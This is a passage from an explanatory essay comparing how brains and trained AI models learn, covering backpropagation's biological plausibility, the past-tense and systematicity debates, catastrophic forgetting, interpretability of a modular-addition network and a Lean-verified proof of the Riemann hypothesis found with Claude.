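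Xu's group looked for this combination inside single cells in the part of the cortex that handles sound. These cells have a long branch, the apical dendrite, that reaches towards the surface of the brain. The researchers used a microscope that can image activity in living tissue to record from the apical dendrite and the body of the same cell. The dendrite mostly carried information about the rule the mouse had inferred, and the cell body mostly about the sound. The researchers designed the task and a computer model to separate these signals from each other and from the mouse's choice. Zhang Yuan, the first author, described this as the hardest part. The researchers also used light to control a type of inhibitory cell, which changed the activity in the dendrites, and watched how the information in the cells changed during the task.

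According to the account, a single neuron is a small computer that compares a guess with the evidence. An ordinary unit in an artificial network does less, since it adds its inputs into one total, but a group of units can do things that a single unit can't. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match one biological neuron. This is a large difference between a neuron and a unit, but it doesn't by itself mean that the brain as a whole works differently from the network as a whole.

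The account's more important claim is that the brain slowly strengthens its synapses only after it has confirmed a guess many times. On this view, the flexible part of learning happens in the cells' activity, and changes to synapses make the result permanent. The experiments it describes measured activity, not the strength of synapses, so this is an interpretation, though a plausible one. It would fit the example of the tenant with the cold shower. It would also make the brain and AI more alike than the title suggests, since a trained language model can also work things out with its weights fixed. Zhang accepts that models can do this but thinks the mechanism is very different.

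### Why brains probably don't use backpropagation

None of these findings explains how a brain improves connections that are many steps away from the result. Dopamine can signal to many cells that an outcome was better than expected, but they all receive much the same signal. Backpropagation, by contrast, calculates each hidden unit's share of the error. Quanta Magazine notes that backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, and biologists have doubted since the 1980s that brains could use it.

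The main difficulty is that each unit's share depends on a weight elsewhere, as unit P's share depended on the weight of its connection to the output. A computer can look up this weight, but in a brain, signals normally cross a synapse in one direction, and P has no known way to detect how strongly its signals affect the next cell. A second set of connections could carry errors backwards, but each one would need to be as strong as the corresponding forward connection and stay so as both changed.

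Timing and negative errors also make backpropagation hard to carry out in the brain. The algorithm first calculates the output, then sends the errors back without changing the values of the units. Feedback connections in the brain change the activity of the cells they reach, so the error would interfere with the signal it is supposed to correct. Errors can also be negative, while a cell's firing rate can't fall below zero.

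Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones, and that fixed random ones often work. Suppose the example network sends its error back with weights of 0.5 to P and 0.3 to Q, instead of the correct 2 and −1, so that the weight to Q has the wrong sign. With the same learning rate of 0.1, P's incoming weight rises to 0.55 and Q's to 1.03, and the outgoing weights change to 2.05 and −0.9 as before. The output rises from 0 to about 0.20, which is closer to the target of 1 but short of the 0.63 that real backpropagation reached. In larger networks, the forward weights tend to align with the random backward ones during training, so the feedback becomes more useful. The method works much less well than backpropagation on difficult tasks such as recognising objects in photographs.

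In *Backpropagation and the brain*, Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020), including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a more general mechanism. They agree that the brain is unlikely to use standard backpropagation. But feedback connections could push a cell's activity towards what would have given a better result, and the cell could then adjust its synapses according to the difference between its activity before and after the push. This would need no separate network for errors, and each synapse would use only information available nearby. In one version, the apical dendrite receives the feedback while the rest of the cell handles the ordinary input. Xu's finding that the two parts of a cell carry different information makes this easier to believe, but his experiment was about a rule the mouse had inferred, not about an error.

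*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song et al., 2024) proposes that the brain may learn by a different principle from backpropagation. Backpropagation changes the weights, which then changes the activity. In this proposal, the activity first settles into the pattern the network should have produced, and then the weights change to make that pattern more likely in future.

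Their example is a bear that goes fishing. When it sees the river, it expects to hear the water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing, though it can still smell the fish. Backpropagation reduces the weights that led from the sight of the river to the expected sound. Some of these weights also lead to the expected smell, so the bear would wrongly expect less salmon as well. In the other method, the network first settles on activity that fits both the silence and the smell. It can then lower the expectation of sound while adjusting other weights to protect the expectation of salmon. Song and colleagues showed that, in simulations, this method learned better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as learning from few examples. It also fitted data from a number of experiments on people and animals.

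No one has directly confirmed any of these proposals in a brain. If Lillicrap and colleagues are right, brains and trained networks do something similar by different means, and step 3 is roughly true at the level of the procedure. If Song and colleagues are right, brains and trained networks differ even in the order of the steps.

Comparing trained networks with trained brains will not show whether both learn by the same rule. University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026) describes artificial networks that learned a version of a task the researchers had taught to mice, in which the right response depends on whether two signals last equally long. The networks developed activity patterns strikingly like those in the mice's brains. Both did better on the hard task if they had started with a simpler one, and both made the same predictable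 errors after poorly organised training. But when a task has few good solutions, two systems can arrive at similar ones even if different rules changed their connections.

### From mice to people

The evidence that people have engrams comes mostly from patients, and nobody has labelled the cells of a human memory and switched them on with light. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, recount the case of Henry Molaison, who could no longer form new memories of events after a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus in 1953. They also mention the surgeon Wilder Penfield, who electrically stimulated parts of the temporal lobe during operations. About 8% of his patients reported vividly reliving scenes from their past. More recently, researchers recording from the human hippocampus and nearby regions have found single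 cells that respond reliably to the same picture or episode.

The hippocampus has a similar structure in all mammals, so human memories of events probably also depend on particular groups of cells. It is less certain that the false memories in mice resemble those in people. People usually acquire false memories from suggestion or by mixing up parts of real experiences, and the researchers say the relation between the two is unclear. Fear of a chamber is also a much simpler memory than knowledge of a novel's plot.

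The evidence on dopamine carries over fairly well to people. Zaghloul and colleagues (2009) recorded from the brain region that contains dopamine cells while patients having surgery for Parkinson's disease played a card game for imaginary money. Some cells fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses. Pessiglione and colleagues (2006) gave healthy volunteers either a drug that raises dopamine or one that blocks it. Those who took the drug that raises dopamine became better at choosing the option that usually paid.

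Single cells in the human brain can also change how they respond after one event. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They found cells that responded to a picture of a particular person but not to a particular place, then showed the patient a picture of that person at that place. Some of these cells began to respond to the place alone, often as soon as the patient had learned the association, which could take one trial. The researchers could not see the synapses, so it is unknown whether the mechanism is the one Bittner found in mice.

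Gidon and colleagues (2020) studied computation within single cells, using human brain tissue that surgeons had removed during operations. Some dendrites responded strongly to a moderate input but weakly to a larger one. A single model dendrite of this kind could detect when exactly one of two inputs was on, a task for which an artificial network needs hidden units. It is much less clear how the human brain determines which of its many synapses to change, because researchers haven't settled that question even for mice.

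## Side-by-side comparisons of people and trained models

Researchers can also give people and trained models the same task and compare the results. If both make the same mistakes in the same order after similar experience, that is some evidence that they learn the same way. The longest-running comparison of this kind concerns the past tense of English verbs.

### A network that learned the past tense

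Children learning English usually go through three stages. At first they use only a few verbs in the past tense, mostly common irregular ones such as "came" and "went", and they get them right. Later they use many more verbs, most of them regular, and begin to make mistakes such as "comed" and "goed" with words they used to get right. They can also now inflect new verbs, so a child who has learned the invented verb "rick" will say that a man "ricked" yesterday. In the third stage, which takes years to reach, they get the irregular forms right again and still give new verbs the regular ending.

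Many linguists concluded that a child in the second stage has learned the rule "add -ed" and applies it too widely. Since no toddler can state the rule, these linguists supposed that the brain stores it in a form that only its language system can read. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland argued instead, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, that a mechanism can behave regularly without containing a stated rule. For example, the cells of a honeycomb are regular because of the forces between balls of wax, and nothing in the wax describes the pattern.

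Their network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with every input connected to every output. These connections had more than 200,000 weights, all of which started at zero. Each unit stood for a short sequence of sound features, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type, so each verb switched on its own set of inputs. The outputs that came on represented the network's attempt at the past tense. The network had no hidden units. Its learning rule was a version of the delta rule and, like the spam filter's crude rule, changed weights by a fixed amount after each error.

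Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, of which 334 were regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. Soon after they added the new verbs, the network's performance on the common irregular verbs fell. For about twenty rounds, forms such as "gived" were stronger in its output than forms such as "gave". The correct forms then recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the verbs in its training set.

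Preschoolers and the network both put regular endings most often on verbs like "blow", whose past tenses follow the least common patterns. Double-marked forms such as "wented" also became relatively more common later in both.

The network also produced past tenses for 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It gave "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", alongside "weeped" and "clinged", so it had picked up some of the minor patterns as well as the main one. Other answers were stranger, and one of its responses to "squat" was "squawked". According to *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, 37 of its 86 answers were wrong or ambiguous.

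### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. They admired the model's precision but thought it explained children's mistakes wrongly. The network began to produce "gived" exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland raised the share of regular verbs in its input, from 20% in the first phase to about 80% in the second.

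Rumelhart and McClelland had defended this change on the grounds that children's vocabularies grow suddenly and that the newer, rarer verbs are mostly regular. Pinker and Prince checked transcripts of four children and found that about half of the verbs the children used were regular at every stage, with no increase before the mistakes began. One girl heard adults use irregular verbs three times as often as regular ones. Plurals are also evidence against this defense. Most common English nouns are regular, so no child goes through a period of hearing mainly irregular plurals. Yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

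Pinker and Prince also showed that a system of explicit rules can make the same mistakes. In their sketch, candidate rules compete, and each gains strength with every verb that fits it. The pattern behind "spoke" fits "speak" closely and at first outscores the regular rule, 0.75 to 0.4. After the learner meets more regular verbs, the regular rule scores 0.8, and the learner produces "speaked". So the rise and fall of "goed" is not enough on its own to establish whether a learner has stored a rule.

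They believed that people have two mechanisms, a memory for irregular forms and a rule for the rest. Some evidence about children fits this view. The psychologist Stan Kuczaj found that a child's age was the best predictor of how many irregular forms she had mastered, as one would expect if she memorises them one at a time. The length of her sentences, a measure of her grammar, was a better predictor of her mastery of regular forms.

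Pinker and Prince wrote, in a letter answering questions from Harnad, that they had never said networks of this kind were in principle unable to learn the past tense. They wanted to know how people learn it, which only evidence about people can settle. In a shorter version of the letter, Prince and Pinker (1988) wrote that their opponents could defend either a particular kind of network, which makes predictions that may turn out to be wrong, or networks in general. Networks in general can be made to compute anything, but a theory based on them "can explain nothing without an appeal to the rules" that the networks happen to carry out.

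### The dispute after modern networks

Later work has answered many of the objections to the 1986 network. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, showed that a network can lose some of what it has learned without any change in its input. The network had to learn a smooth wave with one stretch raised by 0.8. This stretch represented the irregular verbs and supplied about 15% of the examples throughout. The network first raised the stretch by about 0.65. The increase then shrank to 0.43 as the network got better at the rest of the wave, and finally grew to close to 0.8.

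This shows that Rumelhart and McClelland might not have needed their sudden change. But it doesn't yet explain children's errors, because the dip almost disappeared when exceptions made up 40% of the examples. About half of the verbs in Pinker and Prince's transcripts were irregular, so if verbs behaved like Sabatelli's waves, children would hardly ever say "goed". One of the four waves also produced almost no dip, so the effect depends on the details of the main pattern.

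Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, found that a more modern network design overcame most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms without simplifying the task. *Are we there yet?* (2019) agreed that such networks had solved many of the old problems, but found too little evidence that they inflect words as people do. Pinker and Prince's question about people was therefore still open, although success at the task was no longer the issue.

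In *Generalisation regular and irregular morphological patterns*, Prasada and Pinker asked people about invented verbs. People accepted "splung" as the past tense of "spling", which sounds like "cling", but not "nust" as the past tense of "nist". The regular ending didn't seem to depend on similarity. People were as ready to add it to the odd-sounding "ploamph" as to the ordinary-sounding "plip", as one would expect of a rule that applies to any verb. The 1986 network's answers depended heavily on similarity for both regular and irregular endings. McClelland and Patterson disagree with Prasada and Pinker about how people behave as well as about what explains it. They argue that children acquire the regular past tense gradually and that its use depends on the verb's sound and meaning, whereas a rule should arrive suddenly and ignore both.

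Researchers have since asked similar questions about language models. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) tests whether GPT-J, an older model whose training text is public, prefers "-ity" or "-ness" when turning invented adjectives into nouns. The paper then compares GPT-J's choices with those of two simpler models trained on the same words, one that learns rules and one that works by similarity to remembered examples.

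For adjectives ending in "-able" or "-ish", where English is regular, both simpler models matched GPT-J equally well. For "-ous" words, which vary, the best similarity model matched it 70% of the time and the best rule model 66%. The gap is small, but even in the regular classes GPT-J's preferences also depended on how often individual words appeared in its training text, whereas a rule would apply regardless of frequency.

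GPT-J used its examples differently from people. More of the known adjectives that end like the invented "pepulative" take "-ity" than "-ness", but some of the "-ness" words are very common. For example, "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J was more likely to produce "pepulativeness", as if every occurrence of a word counted separately. Hofmann and colleagues argue that people count each word once, however often they hear it. So GPT-J supports Rumelhart and McClelland's idea that regular behaviour needs no stored rule, but it is a poor model of how people learn these endings.

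Models and people can also err in opposite directions. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) compared them on invented Spanish verbs that follow an irregular pattern with no basis in sound or meaning. People were reluctant to extend the pattern to new verbs, and the models extended it too far.

Patterns and rules can coexist in a model. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that the sound feature that decides between "a" and "an" lies along a single direction in a model's stored values for words. This distinction is almost as neat as the rule in a grammar book, though no programmer wrote it into the model.

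Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) reviewed the first 25 years of the debate and wrote that it is not clear who won, which still seems right. The important result for the parity argument is that a system can learn regular behaviour without being given a rule, though whether people do so is a further question.

### Combining familiar parts in new ways

A person who understands "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this ability comes from combining symbols according to rules, and that a network of associations does not guarantee it.

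In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested people and a network on the same invented language, in which instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue one and "lug fep" means three blue ones, then "dax fep" should mean three red ones. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then worked out ten new instructions. The network received the same 14 examples, having already trained on many other invented languages, each with its own words and rules. Its weights stayed fixed during the test.

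| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave each word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

These figures come from sampling the network's answers according to the probabilities it assigned them. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best version of the network made no mistakes.

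The similar scores are impressive, but the similar errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make them. During training, they replaced some correct answers with the kinds of mistakes people make, at about the rate people make them. They also said they were modelling the skill adults have, not how adults acquired it. The network was trained for this one kind of puzzle, while the people brought whatever they had learned from ordinary life.

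In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) tested the method more severely. Their copy of the network answered 95.2% of new instructions correctly on the standard test. But 178 of that test's 200 languages combined kinds of rule that had already appeared together in training, with new words. The network's accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word instructions to 64.5% on eight-word instructions, although all these lengths were within the range it had practised.

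Their most revealing experiment used two rules, one that reversed the order of its parts and one that kept it. The researchers tested an instruction that applied the reversing rule, then the other rule, then the reversing rule again. When they asked separately about the inner part, and then about the outer part with the inner answer filled in, the network got both right 98.8% of the time. When they asked about the whole instruction at once, it was never right, and it mostly answered as though the reversing rule applied all three times. Similarly, one would doubt that a pupil was applying the rules of arithmetic if she could work out 3 × 4, and also 12 + 5, but always got 3 × 4 + 5 wrong.

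Nobody has tested people on these instructions. The experiment shows that the network hadn't fully learned the rules, but it doesn't show a difference from people, who also got a fifth of Lake and Baroni's instructions wrong. These networks are also tiny compared with today's large language models, so we can't tell from their failures what larger models do.

Other results with the same training method are mixed. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) reports that a small network that had learned to move and rotate shapes could combine these steps in ways that were not in its training. Willkomm and colleagues point out that its accuracy on three-step combinations fell from 87% to 21% when researchers removed examples of two-step combinations from its training. The network seems to need practice at combining steps as well as at the steps themselves. Perhaps people do too, since children spend years putting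 words together.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that some network could behave systematically, as one built to carry out explicit rules would. Refuting them would require a method of learning from statistics that reliably produces systematic behaviour, and Lake and Baroni's method doesn't yet do that.

### How much language a child needs

In August 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on interviews that MIT Technology Review had published the day before, not on a new experiment. Michael Frank, a Stanford cognitive scientist and one of the researchers interviewed, said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. If you train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 30 million words, he said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid".

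Current language models train on trillions of words. Three trillion words is 100,000 times the 30 million a toddler might have heard. That ratio exaggerates how much text a model needs just to learn to speak, because much of the training text concerns chemistry, law and other things no toddler knows, but the gap is still enormous.

The amount of text also seems to determine which languages a model handles well. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested people and models on inflecting invented words in several languages, and found that the number of speakers predicted a model's accuracy better than the difficulty of the grammar did. A child learning a language with few speakers, such as Icelandic, isn't at this disadvantage, because she needs only her family and neighbours to talk to her.

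The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on about as much language as a child hears by age ten. On the challenge's own tests, the winning entries in the first round beat some models trained on trillions of words, so models need more language than children partly because their training is wasteful. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, an account by a researcher who took part, reports that borrowing ideas from how children learn and recombining the training data can both help. Entrants struggled to improve their models by adding pictures, although children learning to talk can see what people are talking about.

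Others have had more success with pictures on a smaller task. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* describes a simple network that learned from video from a camera on one baby's head, together with about 250,000 words spoken nearby. It learned to connect some words with the things they name, without any built-in knowledge of language. This is much less than learning to hold a conversation, but it shows that a general learning rule can get some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience.

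Caroline Rowland, a psychologist who studies how children learn language, thinks that the kind of experience matters as much as the amount. "AI systems process data ... but children really live it," she says in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*. Children crawl towards new toys, put them in their mouths and point at what interests them. When a baby points at a dog and her father says "dog", she has chosen her next example and is already paying attention to it. The network trained on the headcam video had no control over its examples. Rowland and her colleagues offer a theory of how children learn, but they don't measure how much pointing or touching reduces the experience children need. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the gap.

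### Learning new things without losing old ones

When Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 verbs, their network temporarily got worse at the ones it had already learned. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe this problem can be. They used backpropagation to teach a network the addition facts that involve 1, such as 1 + 4 and 7 + 1. Once it had learned them all, they taught it the facts that involve 2, without reviewing the first set. The network forgot the first set almost as soon as it started on the second. Researchers now call this catastrophic forgetting. People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but a child who starts learning to add 2 doesn't suddenly forget how to add 1.

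A spam filter that uses the delta rule shows why this happens. The filter has to give the junk message "lottery prize" a score of 1 and the school's message "prize giving" a score of −1. All its weights start at zero.

| Training | Weight of "lottery" | Weight of "prize" | Weight of "giving" | Score of "lottery prize" | Score of "prize giving" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "lottery prize" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
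| Then only "prize giving" | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Both in alternation from the start | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the second row, the filter has learned to handle the school's message by changing a weight that the junk message also needs. It received no signal that this change made the junk message look less like junk. The last row shows that three weights are enough to handle both messages, so the filter forgets because of the order in which the examples arrive, not because it has too few weights.

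In 1995 McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains avoid this problem with two memory systems. The hippocampus quickly stores individual events in patterns that overlap very little. The cortex learns slowly, and the hippocampus replays recent events to it, so the cortex receives new examples mixed with old ones, as in the last row of the table. The small overlap between sets of active cells in a mouse's dentate gyrus fits this proposal. So does the fact that Henry Molaison kept many old memories after losing much of his hippocampus.

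Engineers can similarly reduce forgetting by mixing stored old examples with new ones or by limiting how far important weights may move, but someone has to keep the old data or decide which weights matter. Many companies avoid the problem by leaving a model's weights fixed once people are using it, the practice Sutton complained about.

In some tasks, people learn rules better if they practise one for a while before moving on to another, although that order damaged the filter. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found the same advantage in a network when the network worked out the rules from examples in its input, with its weights fixed. Comparing people only with a network that is changing its weights may therefore make the two look more different than they are. A person learning a simple rule in a psychologist's laboratory may be doing something closer to what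 a trained model does with examples in its input.

### Comparing activity inside brains and models

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, so researchers also compare what happens inside them. In vision research, they usually show an animal and a network the same pictures and test whether the activity of the network's units predicts that of the animal's nerve cells. By this measure, some networks look fairly brain-like.

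Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested the prediction in both directions. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a region that helps monkeys and people recognise objects. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), which announced the study's publication in Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2026, reports that the study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of thing, including bears, chairs and faces, on various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same things as drawings, outlines or other artistic versions.

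The best networks explained about half of the variation in the responses of the monkeys' nerve cells, but those responses predicted many of the networks' units poorly. This can happen when one system contains information that the other lacks. For example, a list of people's heights and birthdays is enough to reproduce a list of their heights, but the heights alone aren't enough to work out the birthdays. The networks seem to recognise objects partly by using features that this part of the monkey brain doesn't use.

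To check whether they had recorded too few nerve cells to predict the units well, the researchers predicted one monkey's cells from another's. This worked equally well in both directions, so the mismatch is probably real, though the missing features might still exist in another part of the brain. Muzellec and Kar also found that the units the nerve cells could predict mattered more for behaviour. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, reports a more specific mismatch in how the cortex and the networks represent an object's position.

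Some of this mismatch seems to depend on how engineers train the networks. According to *1B2A April 2026 Issue 2* (2026), a newsletter's account of a talk by Muzellec, making a network larger or better at a single task made its units harder to predict from the brain, but training it on several tasks that matter to an animal made them easier to predict. A monkey has to grasp, avoid and eat the things it sees, while many vision networks only have to name them.

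In language, the most striking match is in timing. Space Daily's *In January 2026, scientists reported that the human brain processes spoken language* (2026) describes a study led by Ariel Goldstein in Jerusalem. Nine people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains, listened to a half-hour podcast, and a language model processed the same words. The model's early layers best matched the early part of the brain's response, and its deeper layers matched later activity. But any system that turns words into meaning may have to identify the words before it can combine them, so the brain and the model could share this order without sharing a procedure. Like the comparison of trained networks with trained mice, the study couldn't show whether the brain and the model had learned by the same rule.

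In a trained vision network, the activity of successive layers corresponds to successive stages of the brain's visual system. Researchers at Meta used two kinds of brain scan to test whether the error signals that backpropagation sends through the network also correspond to those stages. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) reports that they don't. A brain and a model can therefore process an image in similar stages even though the signals that would change their connections during learning look different. This is another reason to doubt that the brain uses standard backpropagation.

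### Differences of degree and of kind

Whether two learners get similar or different results doesn't prove whether they use the same learning rule. The dentist's spam filter and the lottery company's, for example, gave different results but had the same rule. To decide whether a difference between people and models is one of degree, we can ask whether it would disappear if a model had more or less of something it already has.

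BabyLM has shown that better training can narrow the gap between how much data people and models need. The rest of the gap might come from where each learner starts. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* explains that deep networks need implausible amounts of data because they begin with few expectations about what they will find. A network that has practised on many related tasks, as Lake and Baroni's had, starts the next one with stronger expectations and needs fewer examples. Evolution may have given babies something similar, even though a genome contains no list of synaptic strengths. If so, comparing a newborn with an untrained network is misleading, because the newborn has a head start that evolved over millions of years.

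In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says that AI can "start very dumb and become very smart", which he considers nothing like human learning. People, he says, start out intelligent about simple things and build on that. He points out that a system can outdo biologists at predicting how proteins fold without knowing what a cell is. His description fits a protein model well, but it fits less well a network that has already learned from many tasks, because that network also builds on what it has learned when it is given a new one.

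People and networks differ mostly in how much they forget, because new learning also interferes with people's old memories, and networks forget less when they see old examples again during training. People also have a separate fast memory that retrains a slow one, which is a difference in design, but engineers can copy it. The mismatch Muzellec and Kar found also seems to be partly a difference of degree, because it shrinks with different training.

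Systematic thinking is a better candidate for a difference in kind between people and networks. If people have a mechanism that can combine any ideas, then more practice would only extend the range of combinations a network can handle, and would never give it that mechanism. But people also made errors on Lake and Baroni's test, which leaves room for doubt that they have such a mechanism, or at least that they always use it.

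The other candidate is that children help choose what they learn from. A toddler who keeps dropping a spoon from her high chair to see what happens is producing her own evidence because she wants to know something. A language model in training gets the next sentence whether or not it would be useful. But engineers can build systems that select their own examples, or that act and observe the results, as game-playing programs already do. Such a system has a measure of success that somebody gave it instead of the toddler's curiosity, and people disagree about whether the two differ in kind or only in where they came from.

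## Observation of trained AI systems and what no programmer wrote

People who build a learning system decide more than how to measure its success. To judge whether the system only follows its programming, we need to know which parts of it they wrote and observe what it does after it has learned.

### What engineers write

The table lists the main things engineers write or choose when they build a current language model.

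| What engineers provide | What they settle by it | What they leave to training |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layers of units and how signals combine | The strength of each connection |
| Learning rule | How the weights change after each error | The values the weights end up with |
| Training data | Which texts the model learns to predict | Which patterns it picks up from them |
| Reward | Which attempts score well, such as code that passes its tests | How the model comes to earn a high score |
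| Written guidance | How the company wants the model to behave | Whether it behaves that way |

The learning rule is usually a form of gradient descent. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the learning rule increases the likelihood of whatever led to high scores. Turing wanted to teach his child machine in much the same way.

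Engineers start a neural network's weights at random values, and training then changes them. No programmer writes the final weights or the procedures they implement, so researchers have to examine the network's internals to learn how it works.

### A network that turned addition into rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole procedure that one kind of small network had learned for modular addition. This is the addition used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Their clock had 113 hours, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a single layer. They trained it on pairs of numbers and the correct answers, with the numbers represented only as 113 different symbols, and nobody gave it a method for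 adding them.

The network came to treat each number as an angle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the procedure, which is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock:

1. Turn each number into an angle and store the angle's cosine and sine. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 becomes 150° (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5).
2. Find the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using the school formulas cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, which belong to an angle of 60°.
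3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its own angle and that one. The number 2 sits at 60°, so it scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.
4. Give the answer with the highest score.

With 113 numbers, neighbours on the circle are only about 3° apart, so an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998. The network separates right answers from near misses by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, and adding up the scores. On a circle where each number sits 40 places after the one before, the same wrong answer scores −0.61.

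Nanda and colleagues also followed how the procedure developed. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on others. Much later, it rather suddenly began to get the others right, a change researchers call grokking. The rotation procedure had been gradually growing stronger in the weights for some time, and the test results jumped when training removed the memorised answers that were interfering with it.

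Mathematicians have known these formulas for centuries, but the network's training data contained only sums and answers, so it can't have copied the method from anyone. Engineers don't choose the procedure by choosing a task and supplying the right answers, even for something as simple as addition. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a study by Zhong and colleagues in which transformers learned modular addition either by this "Clock" procedure or by a less familiar "Pizza" procedure, which works from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The same paper mentions networks that learned to add ordinary multi-digit numbers. They handle the digits in parallel and use different procedures for different positions, whereas Marr's cash register worked from the right with a carry.

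This counts against the origin reading, at least if what the makers "put in" has to include the method. The evidence is unusually clean because the researchers knew everything the network had received. By contrast, nobody has recovered the whole procedure of a large language model or can read everything it trained on.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. No proof was known before, so no programmer could have put one into Claude.

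Alpöge says he had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, and that he set the direction of the work. Two quite different ideas already worked together in a simplified setting, and he wanted to combine them in a similar setting for the real problem. The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov that settles an analogous problem. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, roughly how many times an expression equals zero at the same point, and it is hard to find anything like that among whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude had the idea of imitating it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude proposed that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand. Alpöge says this is the step that will astonish other mathematicians. He also says that Claude turned some of his vague intuitions into working mathematics,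 and that it was the expert on other parts where he was not.

This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But he admits that he released the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, which doesn't help his own claim to credit. If he couldn't yet explain part of the argument, he probably didn't supply that part.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. They had confirmed four things:

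- The formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- The proof is valid according to several checking programs, some of which outsiders had written independently.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own check on all 175,187 files and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This doesn't show who had which idea, because the result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

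Two of the proof checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can never accept a false proof. The checkers do what their makers intended, so mathematicians could trust a proof too long for anyone to read. Nobody can prove anything comparable about Claude, but this wasn't necessary because the checkers were available.

Many of the ideas in the proof were surely in Claude's training data. The proof uses many published results, which Rubinstein has begun to list, and Stepanov's argument is well known. Some less famous step might also come from a paper that few people remember, and that would be difficult to rule out. But the training data didn't contain the whole proof, and a human mathematician who proved the hypothesis would have relied on published results too. Delacroix's objection to AlphaGo's move 37, that it was only one of the moves the rules allow, would also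 apply to human proofs, because every proof is a series of steps that the rules of logic allow.

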